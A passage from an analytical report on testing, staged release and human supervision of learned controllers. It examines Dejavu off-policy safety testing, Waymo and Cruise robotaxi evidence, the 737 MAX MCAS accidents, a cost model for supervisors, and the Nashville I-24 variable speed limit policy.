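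This calculation depends on an accurate estimate of how often cut-ins happen, and on staged cut-ins being as varied and difficult as real ones. It also covers only cut-ins. Accelerated testing therefore works best for dangers that engineers already know about. It leaves out unexpected ones, which are a large part of why a supervisor is needed.

Butler and Finelli agree that accelerated testing can work for systems that act rarely. If a system makes one decision a month and each test takes a tenth of a second, the expected time to observe a failure at the aviation standard falls to 16 days. Such tests save no time for a flight controller that acts ten times a second. Butler and Finelli add that each output must be checked for correctness, which may take longer than producing it.

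Another reply is that developers have evidence besides miles driven when they release a car. *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a post to a mailing list on system safety, describes work that revisited Kalra and Paddock's problem and used Bayes' rule to calculate how much driving adds to the confidence developers already had. Suppose that, after inspecting the design and testing it on a track, engineers see a 90% chance that their cars are ten times safer than human drivers and a 10% chance that they are ten times more dangerous. If the fleet then drives 20 million miles without a death, the probability that the cars are dangerous falls from 10% to about 1.3%.

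That is a useful result from less than a tenth of the 275 million miles. But if the engineers had started at 50%, they would end at about 10%. And if the bad possibility were a car only twice as dangerous as a human driver, the same miles would reduce a 10% probability only to 6.8%. A modest amount of driving can rule out a terrible policy but can barely distinguish a good one from one somewhat worse than people. The post also concludes that strong claims remain hard to prove and that the answer depends heavily on prior confidence. For a simulation-trained policy, much of that confidence may come from the simulator.

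### Testing a new policy on an old policy's data

*Probably Safe Sim-to-Real Transfer with Lifetime Validity* (Tangri and Calliess, 2026) describes a more recent method, Dejavu, which tests a new policy on real data without letting it control anything. It requires a safe policy already in operation, called the baseline, and a candidate trained in simulation to replace it. Each harmful event has a penalty, and a policy counts as safe if its expected total penalty, with later penalties discounted, is no higher than a limit ℓ. The test has five steps.

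1. Engineers train the candidate in the simulator, starting from the baseline and usually penalising it for straying too far from the baseline's behaviour. They then freeze it.
2. The baseline keeps running the real system. Engineers record the states it meets, the actions it chooses and the costs that follow.
3. They reweight these records to estimate what the candidate would have cost. If the baseline chooses to brake in some situation half the time and the candidate would do so 60% of the time, each recorded braking gets a weight of 0.6/0.5 = 1.2. The weights multiply from one step to the next, so a long sequence of actions that the candidate favours counts for more.
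4. From the weighted costs, they calculate an upper confidence bound on the candidate's expected cost.
5. If the bound is within the limit, the candidate replaces the baseline. Otherwise, engineers collect more data until the candidate passes, looks very unlikely to pass or exhausts the data budget.

For one recorded run, the estimate in step 3 is

X = Σ γᵗ min(ρ₀ × ρ₁ × … × ρₜ, ρ_max) cₜ

where the sum runs over the recorded steps, cₜ is the cost at step t, ρₜ is the weight for the action taken at that step, and γ discounts later costs. The cap ρ_max stops a few runs with enormous weights from dominating the result. Since recording has to stop somewhere, the test adds the largest cost that could have followed.

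The bound in step 4 has to remain valid however often engineers check it. If they recalculated an ordinary confidence interval after every batch of data, an unsafe candidate would eventually have a good chance of passing by luck. Tangri and Calliess avoid this with a method based on betting. A hypothetical gambler starts with one dollar and bets, before seeing each run, that its cost will be below some value m. If the candidate's true average cost is m or more, the bets are fair at best, and the chance that the gambler ever reaches $20 is at most 5%. If the gambler reaches $20, engineers can reject m and every higher value. The lowest value they can reject is the upper bound.

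A system updated for years will go through many such tests, and a 5% risk in each would soon add up. Dejavu sets one limit on the total risk over the system's life and divides it among the tests in shares of a half, a sixth, a twelfth and so on, which never add up to more than the whole. When a test approves a candidate, its share of the risk is added to the next test's. In the experiments, the total limit was 10%, including 2.5% for the chance that the first policy was unsafe.

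The accuracy of the simulator does not affect this guarantee. A poor simulator produces candidates that fail the test or need more data to pass it. But the guarantee does depend on other assumptions. Costs must have a known maximum, and the multiplied weights must never exceed the cap. Engineers must not use the current baseline's data or test results to train or choose the candidate. The first policy must be safe, or have passed a similar test on its own data. The runs must also be separate and take place under conditions that do not change, and Tangri and Calliess acknowledge that many working systems run continuously and change over time.

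Dejavu was tested on a running robot with a speed limit, a robot that has to avoid hazardous areas, and a small grid world with icy tiles. Each training simulator was deliberately optimistic, and the "real" environments were also simulations, with different settings. Over 20 repetitions per task, Dejavu kept the share of unsafe deployments within the allowed level and earned more reward than the two other methods that stayed safe. One of those two, an older test of the same general kind, hardly improved its policy. A method that learned directly in the target environment earned the most reward but often broke the safety limit.

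The average weight would be exactly 1 if the cap never cut anything off, but it was 0.98 in the grid world, 0.92 in the hazard task and 0.80 in the running task. The second assumption therefore did not quite hold, and the test could have underestimated the candidates' costs. The deployed policies still stayed safe, but in the running task this is an experimental result that the proven guarantee does not cover.

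Dejavu also needs a lot of data to test for rare harms. Suppose the only harm counted is a death, each trip is one run, and the limit is one death per 10 million trips. At a 5% error rate, Tangri and Calliess' lower bound on the data needed implies at least 60 million trips on average, twice what the rule of three requires. The method is better suited to frequent, measurable harms such as hard braking or excess speed. Even then, the baseline must sometimes take the actions the candidate would take, because reweighting the records cannot show what happens after an action that was never taken. When a supervisor overrides the baseline, the next action is not the baseline's, so engineers would need to treat that run separately.

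### Releasing a policy in stages

Since no single test is enough, a cautious developer can release a policy in stages and use each stage to decide whether the next is worth the risk. The first stage is offline testing, which uses simulation, recorded data and closed tracks. It can expose faults cheaply and give some confidence about known dangers. The developer might move on once the policy handles every listed scenario and its results hold up when engineers vary the simulator within the range they have measured.

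In shadow operation, the policy receives live sensor data and chooses actions, but a person or an older controller runs the machine. Engineers compare the two sets of choices to test whether the policy can cope with real observations, and they investigate the disagreements. Shadow operation cannot show how the world would respond to the policy's actions. If the policy would have braked and the driver did not, the data record only what happened without braking. The case for moving to the next stage is strong when engineers have explained the serious disagreements and new ones have become rare.

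In supervised operation, the policy controls the system while a person stands ready to intervene. For the first time, its actions affect its later inputs, and the test includes delays, worn brakes and other people's reactions. The engineers in Nashville also introduced their speed-limit policy in stages, as a later section describes.

The accident rate in supervised operation depends on both the policy and the supervisor. If the policy makes dangerous errors at rate λ and the supervisor catches a fraction h of them, the accident rate is λ(1 − h). If supervisors catch 90% of the errors, removing the supervisors multiplies the accident rate by ten, even with the same policy. A clean accident record therefore supports keeping the current arrangement. To justify less supervision, engineers need to know how often supervisors stepped in and what would have happened if they hadn't. Kalra and Paddock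 note that developers analyse interventions in this way. The analysis usually means simulating the seconds after the takeover, which reintroduces some of the simulator's errors.

Reduced supervision should start with few machines in a limited operating domain. If 100 cars were ten times as dangerous as human drivers, a month of continuous driving would cause about 0.2 deaths on average, while 10,000 such cars would cause about 20. A small release limits the harm if the policy is unsafe, and the developer can expand it as the upper bound on the failure rate falls. It also makes sense to decide beforehand which results would return the policy to the previous stage, because a company that has already removed its supervisors will be reluctant to rehire them.

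Kalra and Paddock similarly recommend pilot studies before widespread use. They also recommend that regulators plan from the start to collect evidence and revise their requirements.

### What operation has shown about robotaxis

Waymo's driverless taxis have now produced evidence that no test before release could have supplied. The peer-reviewed *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks at 56.7 Million Miles* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025) compared the cars' crashes up to January 2025, with nobody behind the wheel, with human benchmarks for the same kinds of vehicle and road in the same places. Crashes between vehicles at intersections that caused a reported injury were 96% less frequent than the benchmark (95% confidence interval 87% to 99%), and those in which an airbag deployed were 91% less frequent (76% to 98%). Serious injuries across all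 crash types were also significantly less frequent.

The differences are large, and their intervals are far from zero. Critics usually object that the researchers work for Waymo, which also supplied the mileage, although the crash reports came from a federal database. The size of the advantage also depends on how the researchers correct for the many crashes that human drivers don't report. Philip Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University who specialises in driverless car safety, has made the other usual objection, that the fleet has not driven far enough to establish its rate of fatal crashes. The rule of three supports his argument. At the average US rate, human drivers would cause about 0.6 deaths in 56.7 million miles, and more than half of all stretches that long would have none.

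The study also combines many versions of the software, so it describes the company's overall record better than the current version's. The cars could also get help from remote staff. The results are good evidence that the whole system, including those staff, caused fewer injuries than human drivers did on those roads. They don't show how the policy would have performed without that help, or how another company's policy would perform.

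### Legal duties after release

The EU's AI Act divides supervision of a high-risk system between the company that provides it and the organisation that uses it. Under Article 14, the provider must design the system so that people can understand its limits, notice when it goes wrong, override it and stop it. Article 26 requires the organisation using the system to assign oversight to people with the competence, training and authority needed, to monitor the system, and to suspend it if it appears to pose a risk. Article 72 requires the provider to collect and analyse data on the system's performance throughout its life, according to a written plan.

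These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but the EU has postponed them. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), they will now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses that the Act lists as high-risk, which include safety components in the management of road traffic and the supply of electricity. For AI in products that already have their own safety laws, they will apply from 2 August 2028.

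Cars and aircraft are mostly outside this system. The Act leaves the details to existing vehicle and aviation law, but the European Commission must take the Act's design requirements into account when it writes new rules under those laws. Those requirements include Article 14 but not Articles 26 and 72, so any duty to staff the oversight of a driverless car or to monitor it after release has to come from other rules. EU type-approval rules for automated driving systems require manufacturers to report on safety in service. In the United States, a standing order from the road safety regulator requires companies to report certain crashes, and the Waymo study took its crash data from these reports.

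Aviation regulators have moved more slowly, which is unsurprising given the low failure rates they demand. The US Federal Aviation Administration's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* (2024) separates learned systems, whose training ends before release, from learning systems, which continue to change in operation. It proposes introducing AI gradually, starting with lower-risk uses and building on experience with them. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency's 2024 guidance on machine learning likewise focuses on systems that assist people or work alongside them, and does not cover systems that learn in flight. A policy that an airline retrained on the ground would count as learned under the American distinction, but each retrained version would still need its own evidence of safety.

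## What do failures in operation cost?

Testing before release misses some rare failures, which then happen in operation. How much to spend on supervision depends on how often they happen, how many of them a supervisor would prevent, and what each failure costs. Investigators have described the consequences of two failures in unusual detail. In one, a robotaxi dragged an injured pedestrian. In the other, two airliners crashed after an automatic controller pushed their noses down.

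### The Cruise crash

Cruise, mostly owned by General Motors, ran driverless taxis in San Francisco. After its worst crash, Cruise (2024) published a report by the law firm Quinn Emanuel, with a technical analysis by the engineering consultancy Exponent.

On the evening of 2 October 2023, an empty Cruise car and a human-driven Nissan were waiting side by side at a red light. When the light turned green, both drove towards a crosswalk on the far side of the junction, where a woman had begun to cross against the signal. She walked through the Cruise car's lane but stopped in the Nissan's because oncoming traffic blocked her way. The Nissan hit her and threw her in front of the Cruise car.

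| Seconds before (−) or after the Cruise car hit her | Event |
|---|---|
| −7.9 | The woman steps into the crosswalk |
| −4.8 | The software's predicted paths for her and the Nissan are consistent with a collision |
| −2.9 | The Nissan hits her at about 22 miles per hour |
| −0.78 | She lands in the Cruise car's lane, 21.5 feet ahead |
| −0.25 | The Cruise car's software orders it to brake and steer |
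| 0 | The Cruise car hits her at 18.6 miles per hour, then runs over her |
| 1.78 | The car stops |
| 1.83 | The car sets off again to pull over, dragging her |
| Within 5 | Remote staff connect to the car |
| 8.8 | The car stops for good, about 20 feet further on |

The car used a deep-learning model to predict where other road users would go. Its planning software checked whether those paths would cross the car's own path, but not whether the Nissan might hit the woman, so the car did not slow down. Exponent concluded that a reasonable human driver would probably have hit her too. But Koopman (2024) argues in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* that the car could have avoided hitting her by braking as soon as she landed in its lane. He also points out that it had accelerated towards her while she was crossing that lane, which California's road rules appear to forbid.

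The dragging is much less disputed. Just before the impact, the car's laser sensors detected only the woman's raised leg, and the software wrongly recorded a collision from the side. The car was programmed to make an emergency stop after a frontal collision, but to pull over into the outermost lane after a side collision. It was already in that lane but kept driving because its map mislabelled the lane's edge. One camera showed her legs throughout, yet the software never identified them. The car stopped when a difference in its wheel speeds triggered a fallback meant for mechanical faults. Exponent found that an attentive human driver would have noticed the impact and would not have driven on without investigating.

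The remote staff, contractors in Arizona, could not have prevented this, because nobody was watching the car continuously and it waited only a twentieth of a second before moving again. It was already pulling over when they connected. They could see and hear the scene, and they later took a request from rescuers to keep the car still. A bystander called the emergency services, and Koopman found no sign that the staff did. Interview notes suggest that two of the contractors had noticed the car moving after the impact, though Quinn Emanuel could not interview either of them. Cruise's crisis team did not work out what had happened until about six hours later.

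*Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* (2024) argues that waiting for remote confirmation or having a safety driver on board could have prevented the dragging. Waiting for confirmation looks like the more certain remedy, because a safety driver was in the car during the fatal 2018 crash in Tempe, Arizona, and did not prevent it. Koopman suggests that criticism of stranded robotaxis may have encouraged Cruise to get its cars out of the way quickly, in which case a rule meant to reduce traffic jams made a serious injury worse.

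California suspended Cruise's driverless permit on 24 October, accusing the company of failing to disclose the dragging. Quinn Emanuel found that employees had tried to show officials the full video, but connection problems probably disrupted it in three meetings and nobody mentioned the dragging aloud. It did not find that they had intended to mislead anyone. Cruise still received a $500,000 fine for lying about the dragging, according to a headline in AP's *GM to retreat from robotaxis* (2024).

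Cruise stopped driverless operations everywhere and recalled 950 units of its driving software. NHTSA's *ADS Software May Improperly Respond After a Crash* (2023) lists an over-the-air update as the remedy. Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024) reported that the chief executive resigned, nine other executives lost their jobs, and the company cancelled its expansion and laid off 24% of its staff.

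In December 2024, General Motors gave up on robotaxis after investing more than $10 billion in Cruise since 2016, according to Reuters' *GM to exit loss-making Cruise robotaxi business* (2024). Panday's *General Motors plans to no longer fund Cruise's robo-taxi development* (2024) reports that the company blamed the time and money needed to expand, along with growing competition, and expected to save more than $1 billion a year. The crash probably made expansion slower and more expensive, but nobody can say how much it contributed to the decision, and the $10 billion is not the cost of the crash.

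The case is mixed evidence about learned policies. A learned model contributed to the first impact by predicting that the woman would be out of the way, but the dragging followed from poor tracking, a map error and a pull-over procedure that engineers had designed. Nothing points to simulation training as the cause. The case does show that a system made of many parts can make a harmful decision faster than any remote supervisor can respond, even when no hardware is broken.

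### The 737 MAX accidents

The Boeing 737 MAX's engines were larger than those on earlier 737s, and in some conditions they tended to push the nose up. To counter this, Boeing added the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which could automatically tilt the stabiliser on the tail to bring the nose down. MCAS followed a written rule rather than a learned policy. The rule depended on the angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the air, and one faulty sensor was enough to activate the system. Pilots could reverse its action with a switch, but if the reading stayed high, MCAS acted again five seconds later.

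*Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), a report by the NTSB, the US transport accident investigator, describes the two crashes that followed. On 29 October 2018, the left sensor on a Lion Air flight from Jakarta read about 20 degrees higher than the right one. MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times in six minutes. The crew fully countered all but the last few pushes, and all 189 people on board died. On 10 March 2019, the sensors on an Ethiopian Airlines flight differed by 59 degrees. The crew apparently switched off the stabiliser's motor, as the emergency procedure required, but the aircraft was still badly out of balance. The motor seems to have been back on about half a minute before the crash, when MCAS acted again. All 157 people on board died, bringing the total deaths to 346.

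In its safety assessment, Boeing had relied on pilots to recognise an unwanted movement of the stabiliser easily and take "immediate action" to correct it, without exceptional skill. It expected them to respond in about four seconds. The record of a U.S. House of Representatives hearing lists a slide from a Boeing document of June 2018 with the description "10 seconds catastrophic". A response only a few seconds slower than Boeing expected could therefore be fatal.

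Simulator tests can mislead engineers about a supervisor as well as about a policy. Boeing tested the pilots' response in a flight simulator by moving the stabiliser as MCAS would, but it didn't simulate the sensor fault that could set MCAS off. In the real flights, that fault also shook the captain's control column, which warns of a stall, and triggered airspeed and altitude alerts. The pilots had to find the cause among several alarms that the test had left out. Flight Safety Foundation reported that Robert Sumwalt, the NTSB's chairman, blamed a gap between what Boeing and the regulator had expected of pilots and what these crews faced.

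Supervision had worked the day before the first crash, when a different crew flew the same Lion Air aircraft with the same sensor error, cut off the stabiliser's motor, and landed safely. But one success is weak evidence of how often other crews would manage it.

Regulators around the world grounded the 737 MAX in March 2019, and the US ban lasted until November 2020. In January 2020, Boeing estimated its costs at about $18.6 billion, made up of compensation for airlines and extra production costs.

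These accidents show that a controller can be unsafe even when engineers can read its rule, if the rule relies on a bad sensor and the safety case assumes a human response that no one has tested. Engineers who replace such a rule with a neural network still have both problems and can no longer read the rule. The accidents don't show how often learned policies fail.

### Kinds of cost

| Kind of cost | Cruise | 737 MAX |
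|---|---|---|
| Injury and death | One severe injury | 346 deaths |
| Damage | No visible structural damage to the car | Two aircraft destroyed |
| Interruption | Driverless service stopped in every city | Airlines without their aircraft, slower production |
| Recall and repair | Software update for 950 units | New software, procedures and training |
| Loss of licence | California permit suspended | Aircraft banned from flying |
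| Loss of trust | Leaders replaced, expansion cancelled | Inquiries into Boeing and its regulator |

Physical damage is a poor guide to the total cost of a failure. Cruise's car was almost unmarked, but the company lost its driverless service. Much of that loss came from how Cruise dealt with regulators, so a company that made the same technical error but reported it promptly might have lost far less. Loss of trust can also spread beyond the company responsible. The House Transportation Committee's *Final Committee Report* on the 737 MAX covers the Federal Aviation Administration's oversight as well as the design of MCAS.

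The consequences also fall on different people. The pedestrian and the passengers suffered the worst harm, while shareholders and staff bore most of the later losses. An interruption in service may affect outsiders more than the operator, as when Waymo's stalled cars held up traffic during the San Francisco blackout.

### One fault in every machine

A fault in a shared policy is present in every machine that runs it, whereas a bad batch of brake parts ends up in only some cars. Cruise's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report* (2023) put the share of its 950 units with the collision fault at 100%. Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) gave the same figure for 300 units recalled that April. Their software could mispredict the movement of buses and tractor-trailers, according to *Ads software error may cause crash* (2023). Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2024) also gave 100% for 1,194 units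 recalled for unexpected braking. Waymo's recall over school buses, discussed later, also concerned behaviour that its cars shared.

An unusual road layout may confuse only some human drivers because their habits differ, but copies of one policy will tend to make the same mistake when given the same sensor readings. An event such as a power cut can trigger that mistake in many machines on the same night. Conventional software has this problem too, as MCAS shows, but it is harder to contain in learned policies because engineers cannot search the network's weights for other situations that would trigger the same mistake.

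One advantage of sharing a policy is that once engineers understand a fault, they can correct it everywhere with one update, whereas what one driver learns rarely reaches other drivers. The number of failures then depends on how long the faulty policy stays in service.

Cruise kept its fleet running after the crash, which its chief executive called an "extremely rare event". On 26 October, 24 days later, Cruise (2023) estimated that the same fault could cause a collision with a risk of serious injury once every 10 million to 100 million miles. Suppose, for illustration, that all 950 units were in cars that drove 100 miles a day. The cars would have covered about 2.3 million miles in those 24 days, with a 2% to 20% chance of another such collision. A fleet ten times as large would have had a 20% to 90% chance.

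### When supervision pays

A simple model compares the losses that a supervisor prevents with the cost of employing one. Supervision pays when

λ × h × L > c

where λ is the number of failures per hour of operation without a supervisor, h is the share of them that the supervisor prevents, L is the average loss per failure, and c is the hourly cost of supervising one machine. That cost includes wages, equipment and needless interventions.

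All the numbers in the following example are invented. A policy fails once every 100,000 hours, a supervisor prevents 60% of the failures, and each failure costs $5 million. Supervision is then worth

(1/100,000) × 0.6 × $5,000,000 = $30 an hour

Suppose wages and equipment for supervision cost $22 an hour, and the supervisor needlessly stops the machine once every ten hours, at a cost of $50 each time. Supervision then costs $27 an hour in total, which is less than it saves by preventing failures. If needless stops happen twice as often, the total rises to $32 an hour, which is more than supervision saves.

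The value of h depends on the arrangement and the type of failure. In the Cruise crash, the remote staff connected after the dragging had begun, so their h for that failure was close to zero. Making the car wait for their approval would have raised h without adding staff.

Suppose the estimate of one failure per 100,000 hours came from a simulator, and the true rate is ten times higher. Supervision is then worth $300 an hour instead of $30. A company whose supervisors cost $40 an hour would dismiss them based on the simulated rate. This saves the company $10 an hour if the simulated rate is right, but loses it $260 an hour if the true rate is ten times higher.

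Because the two mistakes are so unequal, a small doubt is enough to justify keeping the supervisor. Let q be the probability that the higher rate is the true one. The expected value of supervision is

$30 × (1 − q) + $300 × q = $30 + $270q

which exceeds $40 when q is greater than about 3.7%. If engineers begin by thinking the two rates equally likely, they need about 36,000 hours of real operation without a failure to bring q below that level. Failures that a supervisor prevented have to count against the policy in this test.

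The size of the loss matters just as much and is harder to estimate. Cruise's estimate for its collision fault corresponds to one collision every 500,000 to 5 million hours at 20 miles per hour. With a loss of $5 million and the same 60%, preventing that fault alone would be worth only $0.60 to $6 an hour. If a collision might end a business worth $1 billion, preventing the fault would be worth $120 to $1,200 an hour.

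The formula covers one machine at a time, so it leaves out the value of supervisors reporting a shared fault. In a fleet of 1,000 machines that each fail once every 100,000 hours, a failure happens every 100 hours on average. Correcting the fault 30 days sooner avoids about seven failures, or $36 million in losses. In a fleet of ten machines, it avoids an average of $360,000. The larger fleet would have three failures in about 12 days, while the smaller one would take more than three years, so the fault shows up sooner in the larger fleet. But each day of delay after that costs a hundred times as much there. If a supervisor reports a near miss, engineers may be able to correct the fault before the first loss.

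### What the model leaves out

The model treats ten losses of $5 million as equal to one loss of $50 million, which is reasonable for dented cars that an operator can repair or replace. But death and permanent injury are irreversible, and compensation doesn't restore what the victim lost. A very large loss may also bankrupt the company that has to pay for it. For both reasons, it can make sense to pay for more supervision than the average loss would justify.

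The formula also doesn't account for who agreed to the risk. The woman in San Francisco had not ordered a robotaxi or accepted any terms of service. An operator that counts only its own expected losses will choose too little supervision, because it saves the supervisor's entire wage while other people bear part of the harm. Fines and liability can narrow the gap between the operator's losses and the total harm, but only if regulators learn what happened.

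Keeping a policy out of use also causes accidents if the policy is safer than the people it would replace. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that human drivers have 20 serious crashes per million hours, the policy alone has 10, and the policy with a supervisor has 4. Supervision is better if everyone still uses the service. But if the extra cost leads people to drive themselves for half of those hours, there are 2 crashes in the supervised cars and 10 in the others, for a total of 12, compared with 10 if the policy had run alone. In this example, supervision reduces crashes only if the service keeps more than 62.5% of the hours.

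This argument needs good evidence that the policy is safer on its own, and even basic counts can be uncertain. Quinn Emanuel's report described the San Francisco crash as Cruise's first pedestrian injury in more than five million miles. When NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, closed its investigation, it counted five pedestrian collisions in the reports it had reviewed, three of them with injuries. The two counts may cover different periods, but a company that used the lower one could easily conclude that it no longer needed supervisors.

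## How is supervision arranged in controllers already in use?

The share of failures a supervisor prevents depends on what they can see and change, and on how much time they have. These conditions differ greatly among the learned controllers already in use. On Interstate 24 near Nashville, a policy sets speed limits for more than 160,000 vehicles a day without human approval. On an experimental fighter jet, two people in the cockpit can take over at any moment.

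### From a simulated highway to Interstate 24

In *Real-World Deployment and Assessment of a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning-Based Variable Speed Limit*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) describe training the Nashville policy on a simulated seven-mile stretch of the westbound road, with eight signs half a mile apart upstream of a busy on-ramp. In the first hour of each two-hour simulation, traffic arrived at 1,850 vehicles per lane per hour, enough to cause a jam where the ramp traffic merged. The researchers then halved the flow so that the jam cleared. They assumed that only 5% of drivers would choose to obey the signs, although those drivers would also slow the cars behind them.

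Every sign runs a copy of the same network, which uses only local information, so the researchers could add signs without retraining. They tested the policy on 34 signs in a simulation of the full 17-mile westbound route, with several bottlenecks and different levels of driver compliance. Traffic moved better than under a rule-based system that had run on the real road, and speeds varied less.

The next trial was a form of shadow operation using live data from the road's radar sensors. The researchers adjusted the rules around the policy until it behaved satisfactorily. On 8 March 2024, they connected it to 67 signs, 34 westbound and 33 eastbound.

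New versions of the software go through similar stages. The researchers run each one on live data for about a month, then connect it to the control centre's software and compare its responses with a checklist. Only a version that passes controls traffic. They had completed 16 releases by December 2024, and the system was still running when they published their evaluation.

### How the rules correct a decision

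The filter mentioned earlier, which prevents drops of more than 10 miles per hour between neighbouring signs, enforces a rule in the US manual on road signs. The network assigns a probability to each of the five possible limits, and the filter removes any that would break the rule before the policy selects one, a step engineers call masking. The system sets the limits one sign at a time, starting furthest downstream, so the filter can always check a sign's options against the limit at the next sign downstream.

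Three safety guards then check the selected limit. The speed-matching guard applies if the policy selects 30, or if it selects 70 in dense traffic. It replaces that limit with the actual traffic speed, rounded up to the next multiple of ten. If the policy selected 30, the replacement also can't be more than 10 above the limit on the next sign downstream. The traffic authority wanted limits that it could easily explain to drivers, even though this rules out some less obvious ways of smoothing traffic.

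The maximum-limit guard lowers any choice that exceeds the local maximum, which is 55 or 65 on some stretches and 70 on the rest. If a sign would show a higher limit than both its neighbours, the debounce guard lowers it to the higher of the two neighbouring limits, because drivers might otherwise speed up only to slow down again.

The table below follows one decision at six signs. The traffic and the policy's choices are invented, and all speeds are in miles per hour.

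| Sign, in the order drivers reach it | Traffic speed | Limits left by masking | Policy's choice | After speed matching | Limit shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 66 | 30 to 60 | 60 | 60 | 55 |
| 2 | 58 | 30 to 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| 3 | 36 | 30 to 60 | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| 4 | 52 | 30 to 50 | 50 | 50 | 40 |
| 5 | 41 | 30 to 40 | 30 | 40 | 40 |
| 6 | 24 | 30 to 70 | 30 | 30 | 30 |

The software starts at sign 6, where traffic has almost stopped. At sign 5, the policy selects 30 although traffic is moving at 41. Rounding 41 up gives 50, but sign 6 shows 30, so the speed-matching guard sets sign 5 to 40. At sign 1, a local maximum of 55 overrides the choice of 60. Sign 4 is still at 50 between two signs at 40, so the debounce guard lowers it to 40. Drivers approaching the jam see 55, 50, 40, 40, 40 and 30.

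### What the operators do

The researchers' software runs the policy and its guards, then sends the limits to SmartWay CS, the control centre's traffic management software. SmartWay CS checks them against the rules again and displays them on the signs. The centre's operators watch the road, record crashes and other incidents, and can set a lower maximum for roadworks or special events.

The operators are on the loop, but they supervise the road rather than each decision. The 67 signs make about 134 decisions a minute, or 193,000 a day, so an operator who reviewed every one would have less than half a second for each.

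The signs can also alert the operators who supervise the policy to a possible incident. If limits drop at an unusual time or place, some staff check the nearest cameras.

### How often the guards step in

Zhang and colleagues examined 34 million decisions from the first six months and counted how often the policy's choice took effect unchanged and how often a guard changed it. The three right-hand columns of the table cover only the signs with a maximum of 70.

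| Direction and time | Choice stood, all signs | Choice stood, 70 mph signs | Changed by speed matching | Changed by debounce |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Westbound, all day | 81.3% | 98.4% | 1.3% | 0.3% |
| Westbound, rush hour | 78.4% | 93.0% | 5.2% | 1.8% |
| Eastbound, all day | 87.4% | 97.6% | 2.1% | 0.3% |
| Eastbound, rush hour | 84.4% | 86.5% | 11.7% | 1.8% |

The paper's headline figure, that the policy runs up to 98% of the time, is the best of these eight results. The lower figures for all signs are not very worrying, because the policy tends to select 70 everywhere when the road is clear, and the guard has to correct it wherever the local maximum is lower. The rush-hour figures matter more, because most decisions in a day concern free-flowing traffic, where 70 is an easy choice. In the eastbound rush hour, guards changed more than one decision in eight.

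The researchers say the policy acts "without intervention" when these software guards do not intervene. They do not report how often operators changed anything. They also count masking as part of the policy, so the table lists a choice as the policy's own even if masking had already removed the limit that the network rated highest.

A high figure also does not show that the policy chose well, because the guards check for breaches of written rules, and a useless speed limit can comply with all of them. A policy that displayed 50 on every sign all day would score 100% on the 70 mph signs, because it would never select 30 or 70, exceed the maximum or create a bounce.

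### Simulated and real traffic

In their first paper on the signs, Zhang and colleagues measured how much real traffic differed from the simulation. They took 1,000 sets of readings from each of ten simulated runs and ten real westbound rush hours, and compared them using the Wasserstein distance. This is roughly the smallest average change that would turn one set of readings into the other. The simulated runs were very similar to one another, and the real days varied more. The distance between simulation and reality was larger than the distances within either group.

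Some causes are easy to identify. In training, each sensor was beside its sign and sent new data every minute. The real sensors are up to 0.2 miles downstream and send data every 30 seconds, because the equipment changed while the researchers were developing the system. Real drivers and weather also vary in ways that two simulated hours can't reproduce.

The paper cites the override figures as evidence that the policy copes with this mismatch. That is weak support, since the guards mostly measure whether the policy follows the rules. The 2025 evaluation is better evidence because it compares the signs with what traffic did next.

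### Warnings and delays

Zhang and colleagues counted a warning as needed when a vehicle slowed to below 30 mph between two signs, and as successful if the upstream sign showed 30 when the vehicle passed it. They tested this on a stretch of about four miles that 276 cameras observe in detail, during the morning rush hours of 15 weekdays in June 2024.

The policy gave a correct warning in 88.6% of these situations, compared with 74.4% for the older rule-based system, which ran on the same data without controlling the signs. The reported 14% improvement is a difference in percentage points. The policy missed fewer than half as many warnings as the older system. About 1.6% of the policy's warnings were false, nearly the same as for the older system.

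The researchers also scored the policy using the radar data it receives as input, and its success rate rose to 98.0%, from 88.6% on the camera test. The radar averages away short slowdowns that the cameras record, so neither the policy nor the radar test could detect them. Anyone who supervises a controller only through its own sensors is likely to overrate it in the same way. When the researchers fed the policy camera data instead of radar data, its success rate on the camera test rose to 94.0%, so better sensors would improve its performance without retraining.

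The evaluation also covered 546 unexpected jams between January and June 2024, including some from the trial on live data before the launch. On average, the policy responded less than a minute after a jam began, while the older system took 2.15 minutes. Where the control centre had a record of the event, its report came more than nine minutes after the start, which is enough time for each sign to make 18 decisions.

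This comparison is somewhat unfair to the operators. The researchers estimated when each jam began from the same radar data that the policy uses, and an operator may notice a jam before recording it. Still, the eight-minute gap is too large for these two factors to explain entirely. When a jam forms suddenly, the people responsible for the road usually learn about it after the policy has acted.

### Did the road become safer?

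The evaluation's abstract reports a 26% reduction in the crash rate, but the underlying figures are less impressive. The signs went live in June 2023, and the researchers compared the year before with the year after. They separated crashes that happened while the nearest sign showed a reduced limit from those that happened while it showed the maximum. For the year before the launch, they used old sensor data to work out when the signs would have shown a reduced limit.

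| Crashes per month | Year before | Year after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reduced limit showing | 18.4 | 15.8 | −14% |
| Maximum limit showing | 23.6 | 26.5 | +12% |
| Both together | 42.0 | 42.3 | +1% |
| Secondary crashes | 7.2 | 3.6 | −50% |

The 26% appears to come from adding the 14% fall to the 12% rise. This assumes that crashes would have risen by 12% in both groups without the signs. That may be right, because traffic grew by 6.6%, but the total number of crashes hardly changed. If crashes happen independently, chance alone would produce a difference as large as that between 18.4 and 15.8 about one time in eight.

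The halving of secondary crashes, which follow from an earlier incident, is much less likely to be due to chance. But a before-and-after comparison cannot separate the effect of the signs from that of other changes. The same road project includes signals that close blocked lanes and new traffic-light timings for diverted traffic, both of which could also prevent secondary crashes.

The crash figures are also hard to credit to the learned policy, because the older rule-based system ran the signs until 8 March 2024. The policy was in control for little more than a quarter of the year after the launch. The researchers combined the two periods to get a larger sample and describe the results as preliminary. The crash figures give some support to variable speed limits in general, but very little evidence of the value of setting them with a learned policy. The warning and delay results are stronger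 evidence for the policy itself.

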